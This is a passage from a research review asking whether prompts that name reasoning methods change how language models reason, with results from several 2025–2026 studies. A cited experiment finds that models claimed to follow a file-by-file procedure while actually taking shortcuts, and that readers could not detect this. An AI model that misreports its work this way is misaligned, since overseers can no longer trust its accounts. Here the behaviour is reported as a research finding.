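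Named methods might work the same way, with the model ignoring the procedure and reasoning as it usually does. But the evidence is indirect, because a worked example shows the model what a solution looks like, whereas an instruction like "start from the base rate" tells it what to do. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested only one model, which is now very old.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) provides a closer test of a named method. The method is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances when scientists try to refute their own hypotheses. The prompt tells a model to treat the program it is writing as a hypothesis, design severe tests that could prove it wrong, and revise it before answering. İşcan compared this prompt with no method prompt and with two controls. One control kept the Popperian headings but had no instructions under them. The other was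 a placebo of the same length that gave general advice on good programming.

The models wrote programs for HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, and automated tests checked whether the programs worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt at each of 163 problems. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, a tiny model, had eight attempts at each of the 164, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed.

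| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Full Popperian method | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo of the same length | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The small model did much better with the Popperian prompt than with none, but bare headings gave the same score, and the placebo scored only 2.4 points lower. Without those controls, the gain would have looked like an effect of the method. The gain also depends on tests that can pick out the one good program in eight. On its first attempt, the small model with the full method solved only 37.2% of the problems.

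The difference was bigger when a language model did the grading. İşcan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score outputs for three example cases on a 20-point scale. Headings alone averaged 9.1, and the full method averaged 14.4. The grader also gave 10 points to a text that contained the method's labels but no code or procedure. Someone who relied on these scores would have concluded that Popper's method made the programs better.

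However, neither model is well suited to detecting a benefit from the method's content. Claude had almost no room to improve, and a model as small as Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B may be unable to carry out a demanding procedure. Li and colleagues' guidance helped their most accurate models and harmed the weakest, so a method might help most in models whose ability lies between Qwen's and Claude's. For Qwen, the difference between the full method and the placebo could plausibly be anywhere from −4.3 to +9.2 points. And although İşcan matched the placebo to the length of the prompt, the models' replies may still have differed in length.

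İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, applied the same idea to code repair, where a model is told why its program failed and tries again. The placebo kept the layout of the error report but removed the useful content. On 40 tasks that had resisted earlier attempts, a small model with four tries per task passed the visible tests on 10 tasks with real error patterns and 12 with the placebo. İşcan did not test whether the two prompts were equivalent, and a difference of two tasks is too small to show that the placebo was better.

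*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), an earlier study from the same research programme, found that showing a model its failed code with facts about the failure fixed as many programs in total as drawing fresh attempts. It is therefore risky to credit an improvement to error information when the model also got another try. The two approaches fixed different programs, though, so the information may still have had some effect. An error report describes one particular program, whereas a premortem or a base-rate prompt is a general procedure, so the repair results provide little evidence about whether those methods work. The same controls would still be useful for testing them.

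### What is left to gain in reasoning models

If named methods help mainly by making a model reason, they should help less when the model already does so. The evidence on general reasoning prompts largely fits this prediction.

In the Wharton School report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each under every prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 4.4% to 13.5% compared with a request to answer directly. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained 2.9% and 3.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. The prompt also made reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer to answer.

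Even among the older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro became less consistent, which the average doesn't show. The share of questions it got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. The study's baseline was a direct prompt that only asked the models not to reason, so some may have reasoned anyway. Meincke and colleagues also found that many models wrote out some reasoning by default, so an explicit instruction to reason can add less.

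Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models on five sets of questions, using four prompts. One simply asked for an answer and a confidence level, one asked the model to reason step by step, one asked for its confidence at each step, and one asked for five guesses. Averaged over the models, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

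The most careful comparison is from Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*. They tested models on the same multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, using a direct prompt and seven alternative prompts. Eight of the models ran without built-in reasoning, and four were open-weight reasoning models. The table shows the change in accuracy from the direct prompt, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Without built-in reasoning | Reasoning models |
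|---|---|---|
| Recall similar problems, then solve | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Gather information, plan, then solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Use step-by-step inductive reasoning | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Write a background document, then answer from it | −1.09 | −2.95 |

As the sceptics would predict, the five prompts that ask for reasoning had statistically indistinguishable effects, despite being very different. Telling a model to reason as a reliability engineer worked about as well as telling it to make a plan, even though many of the questions were about medicine or other sciences. On reasoning models, none of the five had a measurable effect, which the sceptics would also predict.

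Preet and colleagues' direct prompt also only asked the model not to reason, and left it room for up to 4,096 tokens, so comparisons with that prompt may understate how much reasoning helped the models in the first group. That would not affect the comparison among the five prompts. More seriously, the study covers only multiple-choice questions, and none of the prompts told the model to use base rates, run a premortem or look for reasons its answer might be wrong.

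A different scoring rule could also have changed the table considerably. The prompt about similar problems has the model write three practice questions with answers before it answers the real one. If Preet and colleagues had scored the first answer in each reply instead of the last, that prompt's accuracy would have been 22.50% rather than 52.96%.

These results suggest that "think at length" slightly misdescribes what helps. Repeating the question made the prompt longer but did not improve the answers. More reasoning does not always help either, once a model has started. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, but increasing its reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.57. The model used an average of 590 tokens even with the larger budget, so the extra allowance was mostly irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 406 tokens of reasoning per question on the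 smaller budget and scored exactly as well as it had with none. Ariel and colleagues likewise found on GSM8K that the share of answers with an actual reasoning step predicted the effect on accuracy better than the share of long answers did.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that detailed guidance can hinder a reasoning model by conflicting with the way it tends to solve problems.

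Some prompts had started to lose value before reasoning models became common, though not in every family of models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested older and newer models on 195 programming tasks. Adding two examples to the prompt raised the average number of tasks GPT-3.5 Turbo solved from about 82 to 90, but raised GPT-4o's average only from 83 to 85. Asking GPT-4o to explain its answer step by step slightly lowered its average, to 81. In the Qwen family, examples hurt the older Qwen2 but slightly helped Qwen2.5. None of these is a reasoning model, and differences of two or three tasks could easily be due to chance.

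### What developers advise

Anthropic's guides contain advice for both sides. An older one, *Provide detailed context and instructions*, recommends numbered steps, partly because they make users write in more detail. Its example asks Claude to summarise the key concepts in a chapter, turn each one into a 30-minute lesson plan and design a homework assignment. These steps mostly specify what the user wants and do not tell Claude how to work out which concepts are important.

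In its guide to Claude 4, Anthropic says that users can guide the model's thinking for better results. The sample prompt tells Claude to reflect on the quality of a tool's results and plan its next steps before continuing. This specifies when to think and what to think about, but not how. Anthropic now prefers "think thoroughly" to a hand-written plan, which leaves even more to the model. That preference doesn't rule out numbered steps when the steps are part of what the user wants, as in a safety inspection that has to cover every item on a list.

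### Why length cannot be the whole explanation

Defenders of named methods can reply that some of these methods do harm, whereas if only length mattered, none would, and methods that produce equally long reasoning would score alike. Self-Discover made GPT-4 worse at multi-step arithmetic despite the extra writing. Some of Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting prompts also made predictions worse. In ReasonLab, reasoning models were almost 3 points less accurate when they first wrote a background document, probably because they then relied on a document that could contain mistakes.

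This refutes the claim that content never matters, but it is weaker support for using named methods. A bad plan can spoil reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded, even if no plan improves on what the model would do by itself. To show that a method's content helps, researchers need to show that the method beats a different prompt that makes the model reason as much.

Javadov and colleagues came close to this when NeuReasoner beat alternatives that used as many calls. Rudyk and colleagues found another difference that a request to reason cannot explain. GPT-4o solved an average of 81 programming tasks when asked to explain its answer step by step, and 90 when the same request came with examples of correct and incorrect explanations. With ordinary examples and no such request, it solved 85. But examples also show the model what kind of program the user expects, so this gain may come from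 information about the task rather than a better way of reasoning.

In a further experiment, Mei and colleagues varied the instruction but kept the material the same. A reasoning model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A fresh copy then read the reasoning and gave a new confidence level, without changing the answer. Average calibration became slightly worse when the copy was told simply to reason about the uncertainty, but improved when it was told to look for flaws in the reasoning. The researchers did not match the length of the two reviews, but the difference suggests that it matters what a model looks for when it thinks again. Looking for flaws made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 better calibrated, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

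## The view that models adopt the wording and reason as they would have anyway

The most sceptical view is that a model only uses a method's vocabulary and reasons as it would have anyway. This is hard to test when the method suits the problem, because a model that uses deduction on a logic puzzle when asked to might have done so without being asked. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models instructions that often did not suit the problem, so that following the instruction would look different from reasoning as usual.

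### Asking for the wrong kind of reasoning

The experiment used three broad types of inference. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and its conclusion must be true if the premises are. Induction derives a general rule from examples. Abduction looks for the hypothesis that best explains an observation, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Each prompt told the model that it was a logician, described one of the three types and asked for detailed reasoning.

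The questions came from four datasets. FOLIO questions require deduction to decide whether a claim follows from written premises. SPR questions require induction to find the next number in a sequence. αNLI questions require abduction to choose which of two events better explains what happened between the given beginning and end of a story. RECV contains claims from Wikipedia and Twitter to check against evidence, and people had labelled each claim as needing deduction or abduction.

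Tan and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, Llama, Qwen and Olmo. They had GPT-5.1 judge the other models' written reasoning by answering the question "What type of reasoning is the following process?" Gemini 3 Flash judged GPT-5.1's reasoning.

If t is the type that suits the question, t′ the type in the instruction and t̂ the type the judge reports, then a reply is

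compliant if t̂ = t′, and sensible if t̂ = t

On average, the replies divided as follows.

| Judged type of reasoning | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Suits the question but not the instruction | 43.5% |
| Matches both | 32.2% |
| Follows the instruction but does not suit the question | 18.6% |
| Matches neither | 5.7% |

These are shares of all replies, including those where the instruction suited the question. Each question came with all three instructions, of which one suited it and two did not. The 43.5% and the 18.6% can come only from the two-thirds of replies where the instruction and the question conflicted. Among those, about 65% used the type of reasoning that suited the question, and about 28% followed the instruction.

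The instructions had some effect. About 97% of replies used the type of reasoning that suited the question when the instruction called for it, compared with 65% when the instruction conflicted with it. If the models had ignored the instructions completely, the two figures would be the same. By the judge's labels, the models reasoned as they would have anyway in about two-thirds of the conflicts.

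Llama 3.1 8B was the most compliant model, at 65.1%, and the least sensible, at 58.2%. GPT-5.1 was the most sensible, at 88.1%. Olmo 3 7B complied only 39% of the time, not much more than the third of cases in which a model that always used the suitable type would comply by coincidence. Turning on Qwen's built-in thinking made it more sensible and less compliant. If that holds for reasoning models generally, they may be harder to steer away from their usual approach than the models for which people first wrote method prompts.

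Ignoring a bad instruction is not necessarily a fault. A person told to use deduction on a mystery might also notice the mismatch and switch. Some of the instructions were also impossible to follow literally. The deductive prompt begins with the statement that the model has a general rule, but a number sequence comes without one. The types also overlap. The inductive prompt has two steps, inferring a rule and using it to make predictions, and the second is deduction, so the judge had to decide which type was dominant.

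The results therefore apply most directly to methods that don't fit the task. Someone who asks for a premortem of a project plan has usually chosen a method that fits, and a premortem can involve all three types of inference.

### Abductive words and deductive steps

One reply from Llama 3.3 70B is a clear case of lexical mirroring. The prompt told the model to use abduction to judge the claim that Montana is home to the city of Missoula. One premise listed Missoula among Montana's cities.

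The model wrote that it would "apply abductive reasoning to find the most probable and simplest hypothesis", repeating the prompt's terms. It then went through the premises, found the one that stated the answer, noted that none of the others contradicted it and accepted the claim. It never proposed a rival hypothesis or compared explanations. The judge labelled the reasoning deductive despite the abductive vocabulary.

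Tan and colleagues conclude that the model knows the requested type is inappropriate and that its apparent compliance hides its true reasoning. The reply shows only that the label and the steps do not match, not that the model recognised the mismatch. The model may not have used the deductive steps to reach its answer either, since a model of this size has probably learned where Missoula is. The case illustrates mirroring but cannot show how common it is.

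### Whether the type of reasoning affected accuracy

Models were less accurate on the logic problems when they followed an unsuitable instruction. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 88% of FOLIO problems correctly when it used deduction, whether or not the prompt had asked for it, but only 42% when it followed an instruction to use another method. Six other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 7 to 31 points, and there was no result to compare for GPT-5.1. The pattern mostly disappeared on claim-checking, where GPT-5.1 scored 79% when its reasoning matched both the instruction and the question, and 81% when it followed an unsuitable instruction.

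Tan and colleagues infer that accuracy depends mainly on whether the reasoning suits the task. But the models' own behavior determined which group their answers fell into. A model may follow a bad instruction mostly on questions that are hard for it, where it would have done badly anyway. It is fairer to compare results by the instruction the researchers assigned, whether or not the model followed it. The table averages their results over the eight models.

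| Dataset (suitable type) | Direct prompt | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (deduction) | 65.1% | 73.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| SPR (induction) | 53.1% | 66.6% | 62.8% | 63.7% |
| αNLI (abduction) | 75.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 74.1% |
| RECV (deduction or abduction) | 77.9% | 76.6% | 79.6% | 80.2% |

On the logic problems and the number sequences, all three instructions beat the direct prompt, even when they named the wrong type of reasoning. Naming the right type added about 4 more points on the logic problems. On the sequences, the right type, induction, did worst of the three, mainly because Olmo 3.1 32B scored 57% when told to use it and 81% with deduction. Without that model, the three averages are within about a point of each other.

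The Olmo models also account for the low scores on the story task. The smaller one got 25% with the deductive prompt, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. For the other six models, the three instructions again gave nearly equal results, between 78% and 80%.

For most of these models, then, the type of reasoning named in the prompt made little difference. The sceptical view predicts this, but we would also expect it if the models did change their reasoning and any careful reasoning was good enough.

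### Signs outside the text

Tan and colleagues also looked for effects that do not depend on what the model writes. They first measured the six open models' confidence. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

Wrong answers came with slightly more confidence when the reply followed the instructed method, averaging 0.566 compared with 0.483 when it did not. For right answers, the averages were 0.712 and 0.694. With so many replies, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effects are tiny, at 0.12 and 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers interpret them as slight conflict between the instruction and the model's own tendency. However, most of the compliant replies came from cases where the instruction suited the question, so the comparison mixes the effect of following an instruction with that of receiving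 a suitable one.

They next trained probes on the open models' internal activity while the models processed the question. The probes identified the type of reasoning specified in the prompt almost perfectly, even when the reply did not use it. Probes predicted only moderately well whether the reply would use that type of reasoning, and in Olmo and Qwen these predictions were most accurate in the middle and late layers of the network.

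So when models ignore an instruction, it is not because they have lost track of it. But the probe result does not show that they understand what deduction is, because there were only three prompts, each with fixed wording, and a probe could tell them apart by traces of that wording. The probe for compliance may also have used a shortcut. Replies almost always complied when the instruction suited the question, so a probe that detected only this fit could predict compliance fairly well.

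Steering goes further than probing because it changes the activity. The researchers paired compliant and non-compliant replies to the same question and averaged the difference in activity between them:

v = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ [h(q, r₊) − h(q, r₋)]

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, q a question, r₊ a compliant reply, r₋ a non-compliant one, and D the set of pairs. Both replies in a pair responded to the same instruction and were either both right or both wrong, so that v would capture compliance and not correctness. While the model ran, the researchers multiplied v by a number μ, which set the strength and direction of the change, and added the result to the model's activity.

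They applied this mainly to Olmo 3 7B, the least compliant model, and raised compliance by up to 29%. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On the story task with the abductive prompt, accuracy fell as μ rose, partly because the model stopped putting its answer in the required tags. With the other two prompts, accuracy fell at first and then recovered.

A negative μ, which pushed the model away from compliance, improved accuracy with all three prompts. It also made the model more likely to answer without reasoning, which may fully explain the improvement. Olmo 3 7B scored 60% on this task with the direct prompt and between 25% and 57% when told how to reason.

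Steering shows that a model's internal activity affects which type of reasoning the judge sees in its text. It doesn't establish whether the model reached its answer by a different procedure, because success is still judged from the text.

### What a judge can learn from text

Tan and colleagues checked the judge against people. Two people labelled 360 replies, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.1 matched the final labels 89% of the time. Their other measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

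κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-5.1 scored 0.84 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.83, which is high. Gemini often mistook abduction for induction, and GPT-5.1 put some deductive replies in none of the three categories. An error rate of 11% is still larger than the 5.7% of replies that matched neither the instruction nor the question, so some of those replies may be mistakes by the judge.

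People do not always agree so well about what kind of reasoning a text contains. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled written reasoning as formal or everyday. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 on a reasoning model's text and 0.15 on text from a version of the same model without built-in reasoning. A revised labelling scheme raised these to 0.48 and 0.19.

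The judge classifies only what the model wrote, so even perfect classification would not answer the main objection. A model could settle on an answer immediately and then write out three hypotheses and compare them, and the judge would correctly call the text abductive. High agreement with people shows only that the judge classifies text as they do. The 18.6% of replies that followed an unsuitable instruction are therefore not direct evidence that the instruction changed the computation. For the same reason, the 43.5% that kept to the suitable type, the figure sceptics favour, are not direct evidence that the computation stayed the same.

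Researchers can check more reliably whether a model followed a method when the method requires actions that leave a record. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to "open each file individually" and compared what they said with a log of what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but took a shortcut each time. None of the six models complied in any session under the default conditions. Nine people who read only the models' text identified none of 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

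These models are now old, and the result depended heavily on the set-up. Compliance rose to about 75% when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, and it was 97% on a task that asked for an audit trail. Still, the experiment shows that a model can describe a procedure convincingly without carrying it out, and that readers cannot easily tell.

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, models that write and change software on their own. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 written instructions against the changes that agents saved. Agents followed the average instruction 59.8% of the time. For the 50 instructions about the development process, which are the closest to a named method, the average was 34.0%. Agents rarely followed an instruction only some of the time. They followed 54.4% of all the instructions whenever those instructions applied and never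 followed 37.3%.

### Instructions that a program can check

Researchers can also avoid relying on a judge by giving instructions that a simple program can check. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReasonIF* with six open reasoning models and 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question came with one of six instructions: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. The researchers applied the instructions either to the reasoning or to the answer that follows it.

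On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their reasoning texts and 57.3% of their answers. The best model did so in 25.0% of its reasoning texts and 78.7% of its answers. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language requested, but no model reasoned in JSON or in capitals. Some of the successes may be accidental, because Kwon and colleagues set the word limit so that a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary reasoning texts would already meet it.

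*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, also reports that models follow instructions less in their reasoning than in their answers. For named methods, this suggests that an answer can read like a premortem or a Bayesian update even when the reasoning before it was neither.

Models also complied less on datasets they found harder, though this finding is rough because there were only five datasets per model. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but every model's compliance remained below 45%.

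Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples of reasoning that followed the instructions. The model's compliance rose from 0.11 to 0.27, but its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Further training raised compliance to 0.44 and cut accuracy to 0.68. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to differences between the training examples and the test questions.

Format instructions are an imperfect stand-in for reasoning methods because a model can follow them perfectly without changing how it reasons. For capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, Kwon and colleagues made their training examples by running the model's existing reasoning through a program that changed the format and left every step the same. An instruction to start from a base rate, however, requires the model to reason differently.

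Reinforcement learning also gives models less incentive to follow format instructions than to follow useful methods, because it rewards correct answers, and avoiding commas does not make an answer more correct. Format instructions may even make answers less accurate. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached similar constraints to mathematics problems, and 21 of 23 reasoning models solved fewer problems. The most compliant model met all its constraints on only 50.7% of the problems. A useful method can contribute to the answer, so a model that ignores a ban on commas might still follow a request to work backwards from the goal. Compliance with methods can be much higher, as in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025), where models mostly followed the strategy requested for logic puzzles.

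Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, also had trouble getting models to reason differently. As a minimal check, they told open reasoning models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." None did so reliably. The Qwen3 models often put the sentence at the start of their answer instead.

The researchers then had each Qwen3 model summarise its reasoning as a list of steps and edit the list. The model added steps that tended to accompany right answers, such as checking that an approach applies to the problem, and removed steps that tended to accompany wrong ones. It then expanded the edited list into full reasoning and answered from that. On graduate-level science questions, this raised the accuracy of three of the four models by 3.3% to 5.7%.

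Summarising and expanding the reasoning without editing it did not produce the same gains, so the edits made a difference. Summarising hurt the fourth model so much that it did worse than with its original reasoning, although the edits still helped. For these models at least, changing the reasoning steps could improve the answers, even though the models did not reliably include a single requested sentence in their reasoning.

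## What happens when many methods are tested against one another

Most of the experiments so far compared one method with one or two baselines. Researchers can test many methods on the same questions to see whether it matters which one the prompt names. If a named method supplies a better procedure, methods that suit the task should beat the others. If any careful reasoning works equally well, or if models only use the method's vocabulary, the scores should be about equal. To tell the last two explanations apart, researchers also need evidence of whether the models reasoned differently.

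### Four strategies for logic puzzles

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues looked at both accuracy and compliance in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*. They used four strategies from research on how people and models solve deductive problems. Their larger test set, TruthQuest, has 2,400 puzzles about characters who either always tell the truth or always lie. In one puzzle, A says that if C is a truth-teller, then B is a liar. B says that A is a truth-teller if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is a truth-teller.

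Supposition following starts with an assumption, here that A is lying. A's statement is then false, which requires both B and C to be truth-tellers. But C says that A is a truth-teller, which contradicts the assumption, so A tells the truth. C must therefore be a truth-teller too, and A's statement then implies that B is a liar.

Chain construction reaches the answer without making an assumption, by deriving each step from earlier ones. C's statement implies that A and C are the same type. B says they are different types, so B is lying. That makes A's statement true, so A is a truth-teller and so is C.

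The compound strategy combines statements into intermediate conclusions, then builds on them. Concatenation joins several statements into a single statement containing everything they imply together. The four strategies overlap, since the chain above also has intermediate conclusions.

Four prompts each described one strategy and listed its steps. The fifth, the baseline, named no strategy, but all five ended with "Let's think step by step".

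The researchers labelled 100 replies to each prompt by hand. They tested Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and R1-Distill, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The table shows how often each strategy appeared when the prompt named no strategy and when it asked for that one.

| Strategy | Phi-4, not asked | Phi-4, asked | R1-Distill, not asked | R1-Distill, asked |
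|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 64% | 81% |
| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 11% | 53% |
| Compound strategy | 12% | 81% | 34% | 78% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 2% | 32% |

Both models usually made suppositions when they weren't prompted to use a strategy, but the prompts changed this considerably. Phi-4 used the compound strategy 69 percentage points more often when asked. Compliance was higher than in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where most of the instructions did not suit the question. But some replies may have been counted as following a strategy when they only echoed the prompt's wording, because annotators were told that words such as "suppose" or "link" made it very likely that a reply followed the matching strategy.

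Accuracy hardly changed. The second test set, ZebraLogic, has 1,000 puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and with which pet. The researchers used Qwen3 8B instead of R1-Distill on this set because R1-Distill solved only about 15% of the puzzles.

| Prompt | Phi-4, TruthQuest | Phi-4, ZebraLogic | R1-Distill, TruthQuest | Qwen3, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
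| No strategy | 47.2% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 32.0% |
| Supposition following | 45.1% | 26.6% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Chain construction | 49.0% | 25.1% | 62.5% | 32.0% |
| Compound strategy | 47.1% | 27.0% | 61.4% | 31.0% |
| Concatenation | 47.4% | 25.2% | 63.0% | 31.9% |

The largest gain over the baseline is 1.8 points, and with 2,400 puzzles each score has a standard error of about 1 point. Accuracy therefore stayed nearly the same, although the written reasoning changed a great deal. Sceptics explain this by saying that the new steps did not affect the answer. But the steps may have affected it, and all four strategies may be about equally good for these puzzles. As the example shows, two quite different strategies can both solve a puzzle if the model makes no mistakes.

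On ZebraLogic, the strategies helped Phi-4 with easy puzzles but hurt it on hard ones, a difference the averages don't show. Phi-4 solved 58.6% of the easy puzzles with no strategy and between 62.9% and 65.3% with one. On the hard puzzles, its score fell from 15.1% to between 9.4% and 12.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strategies made the model run out of tokens when a puzzle had many clues. Qwen3, by contrast, solved 93.5% of the easy puzzles with no strategy and slightly fewer with each of the four strategies.

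### How much a perfect choice of strategy would add

Strategies with equal average scores can solve very different sets of puzzles. If they do, a model that could always choose the right strategy would score much higher than one that used a single strategy throughout. Zhang and colleagues measured this with an "oracle", which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of the four strategy prompts led to the right answer. For Phi-4 on TruthQuest, the oracle scored 82.9%, about 34 points above the best single prompt. They conclude that the strategies have complementary strengths.

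The oracle also gets four attempts at each puzzle, however, and the model picks its words partly at random. A model that gets a puzzle wrong once may get it right the next time with exactly the same prompt. If the four attempts were independent and every puzzle equally hard, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.451) × (1 − 0.490) × (1 − 0.471) × (1 − 0.474) ≈ 0.92

The measured 82.9% is lower than that, so four independent attempts would do better than the four strategies did. The same holds for the other results. Independent attempts would give R1-Distill 98%, compared with an oracle score of 90.1%. On ZebraLogic they would give Phi-4 70% and Qwen3 78%, but the oracle scores were 37.7% and 36.4%, because the models fail some large puzzles whatever the prompt.

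Of course, puzzles are not equally hard, so repeating one prompt four times would not reach 92% either. But it could easily reach the oracle's score. Suppose that Phi-4 can never solve 13% of the puzzles and has a 54% chance on each of the rest every time it tries. It would then average 47% on a single attempt, as it did with no strategy. Over four attempts it would solve

0.87 × (1 − 0.46⁴) ≈ 0.83

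of the puzzles at least once. That matches the oracle with no help from the strategies. Lucky guesses also count, and a puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers.

Four strategies should therefore be compared with four runs of one prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran the no-strategy prompt four times on each puzzle to measure the model's confidence, but they do not report how often at least one of those runs was right. Until someone makes that comparison, the oracle score is an upper limit on what choosing well could achieve, not evidence that different puzzles need different strategies.

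The attempts to combine the strategies have the same problem. Taking the most common answer raised Phi-4's score on TruthQuest to 54.9%, from 49.0% with the best single prompt. Breaking ties by the probability the model assigned to each reply raised it to 57.3%. On ZebraLogic, taking the most common answer added 0.6 points for Phi-4 and nothing for Qwen3. But voting often helps even when all the answers come from one prompt, as in self-consistency, so the gains may not come from combining different strategies.

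### Five prompt styles and fifteen models

The logic study tested only three fairly small models. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompting styles on 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. AI researchers named these styles, though some borrow ideas from human problem-solving. One was chain of thought. Two others, tree of thoughts and algorithm of thoughts, are meant to search through possible solutions. The last two, sketch of thought and chain of draft, keep the reasoning short.

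No style was best on every task. Chain of thought did best on the school-level math problems of GSM8K for small, medium and large models. Sketch of thought did best on LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. In large models only, the two search styles had an advantage on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

In one game the numbers were 2, 3, 13 and 13. With chain of thought, the model tried eight combinations and concluded that there was no solution. With algorithm of thoughts, it found the solution 13 × 3 − 13 − 2. This kind of result is expected if methods supply a better procedure, because systematic search helps in this game but usually doesn't in a word problem.

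The prompts differed in more than style, though. The sketch and draft prompts included worked examples, with more than 20 in the draft prompt, while the chain-of-thought prompt had none. Sketch of thought's success on LogiQA may be partly due to its examples. The method names are also used loosely. The sample prompt for algorithm of thoughts contains instructions for a forward analysis and then a backward check, not the search with backtracking that the name refers to.

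Some of the scores probably measure formatting. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the best style for medium-sized models barely exceeded 6%. Guo and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of knowledge, but a model that knew nothing should score about 20% by guessing at random. Their sample prompt contains a question about where a lizard probably lives, with options labelled A to E, but then calls for a "final numerical answer". They also found that small models often put answers in the wrong format, which an automatic scorer could count as wrong.

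They then tried to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the best style for each question, as an oracle would. It learned to pick chain of draft for almost every question, and did no better than it did with a single fixed style.

In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) also found that a prompt's effect depended on the model. They gave 14 models 160 short logical arguments to judge. Adding four worked examples lowered average accuracy by 3.57 points. Their step-by-step prompt still told the model to respond with exactly one word, so it may have produced little written reasoning.

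### Thirty-eight prompts for forecasting

The choice of method should matter more in forecasting than in puzzles, where many procedures lead to a definite solution, because a forecaster has to decide what evidence to use and how much weight to give it. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote 37 method prompts and a control, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The control prompt asked only for a probability in a set format. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. One question was whether X, the social media company, would declare bankruptcy that year.

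They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to an event, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scores run from 0 to 1, lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025). The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only modestly better than always answering 50%.

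Schoenegger and colleagues planned two analyses in advance. The main one accounted for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data. The simpler one treated every forecast as separate, which overstates the evidence because four models often go wrong on the same question. Both corrected for multiple comparisons, since about two of the 37 prompts would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The table shows the change in Brier score from the control, with an asterisk where the change remained significant after the correction.

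| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (how many of 100 similar cases?) | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Step back to a general principle | −0.011 | −0.015* |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033* | +0.028* |

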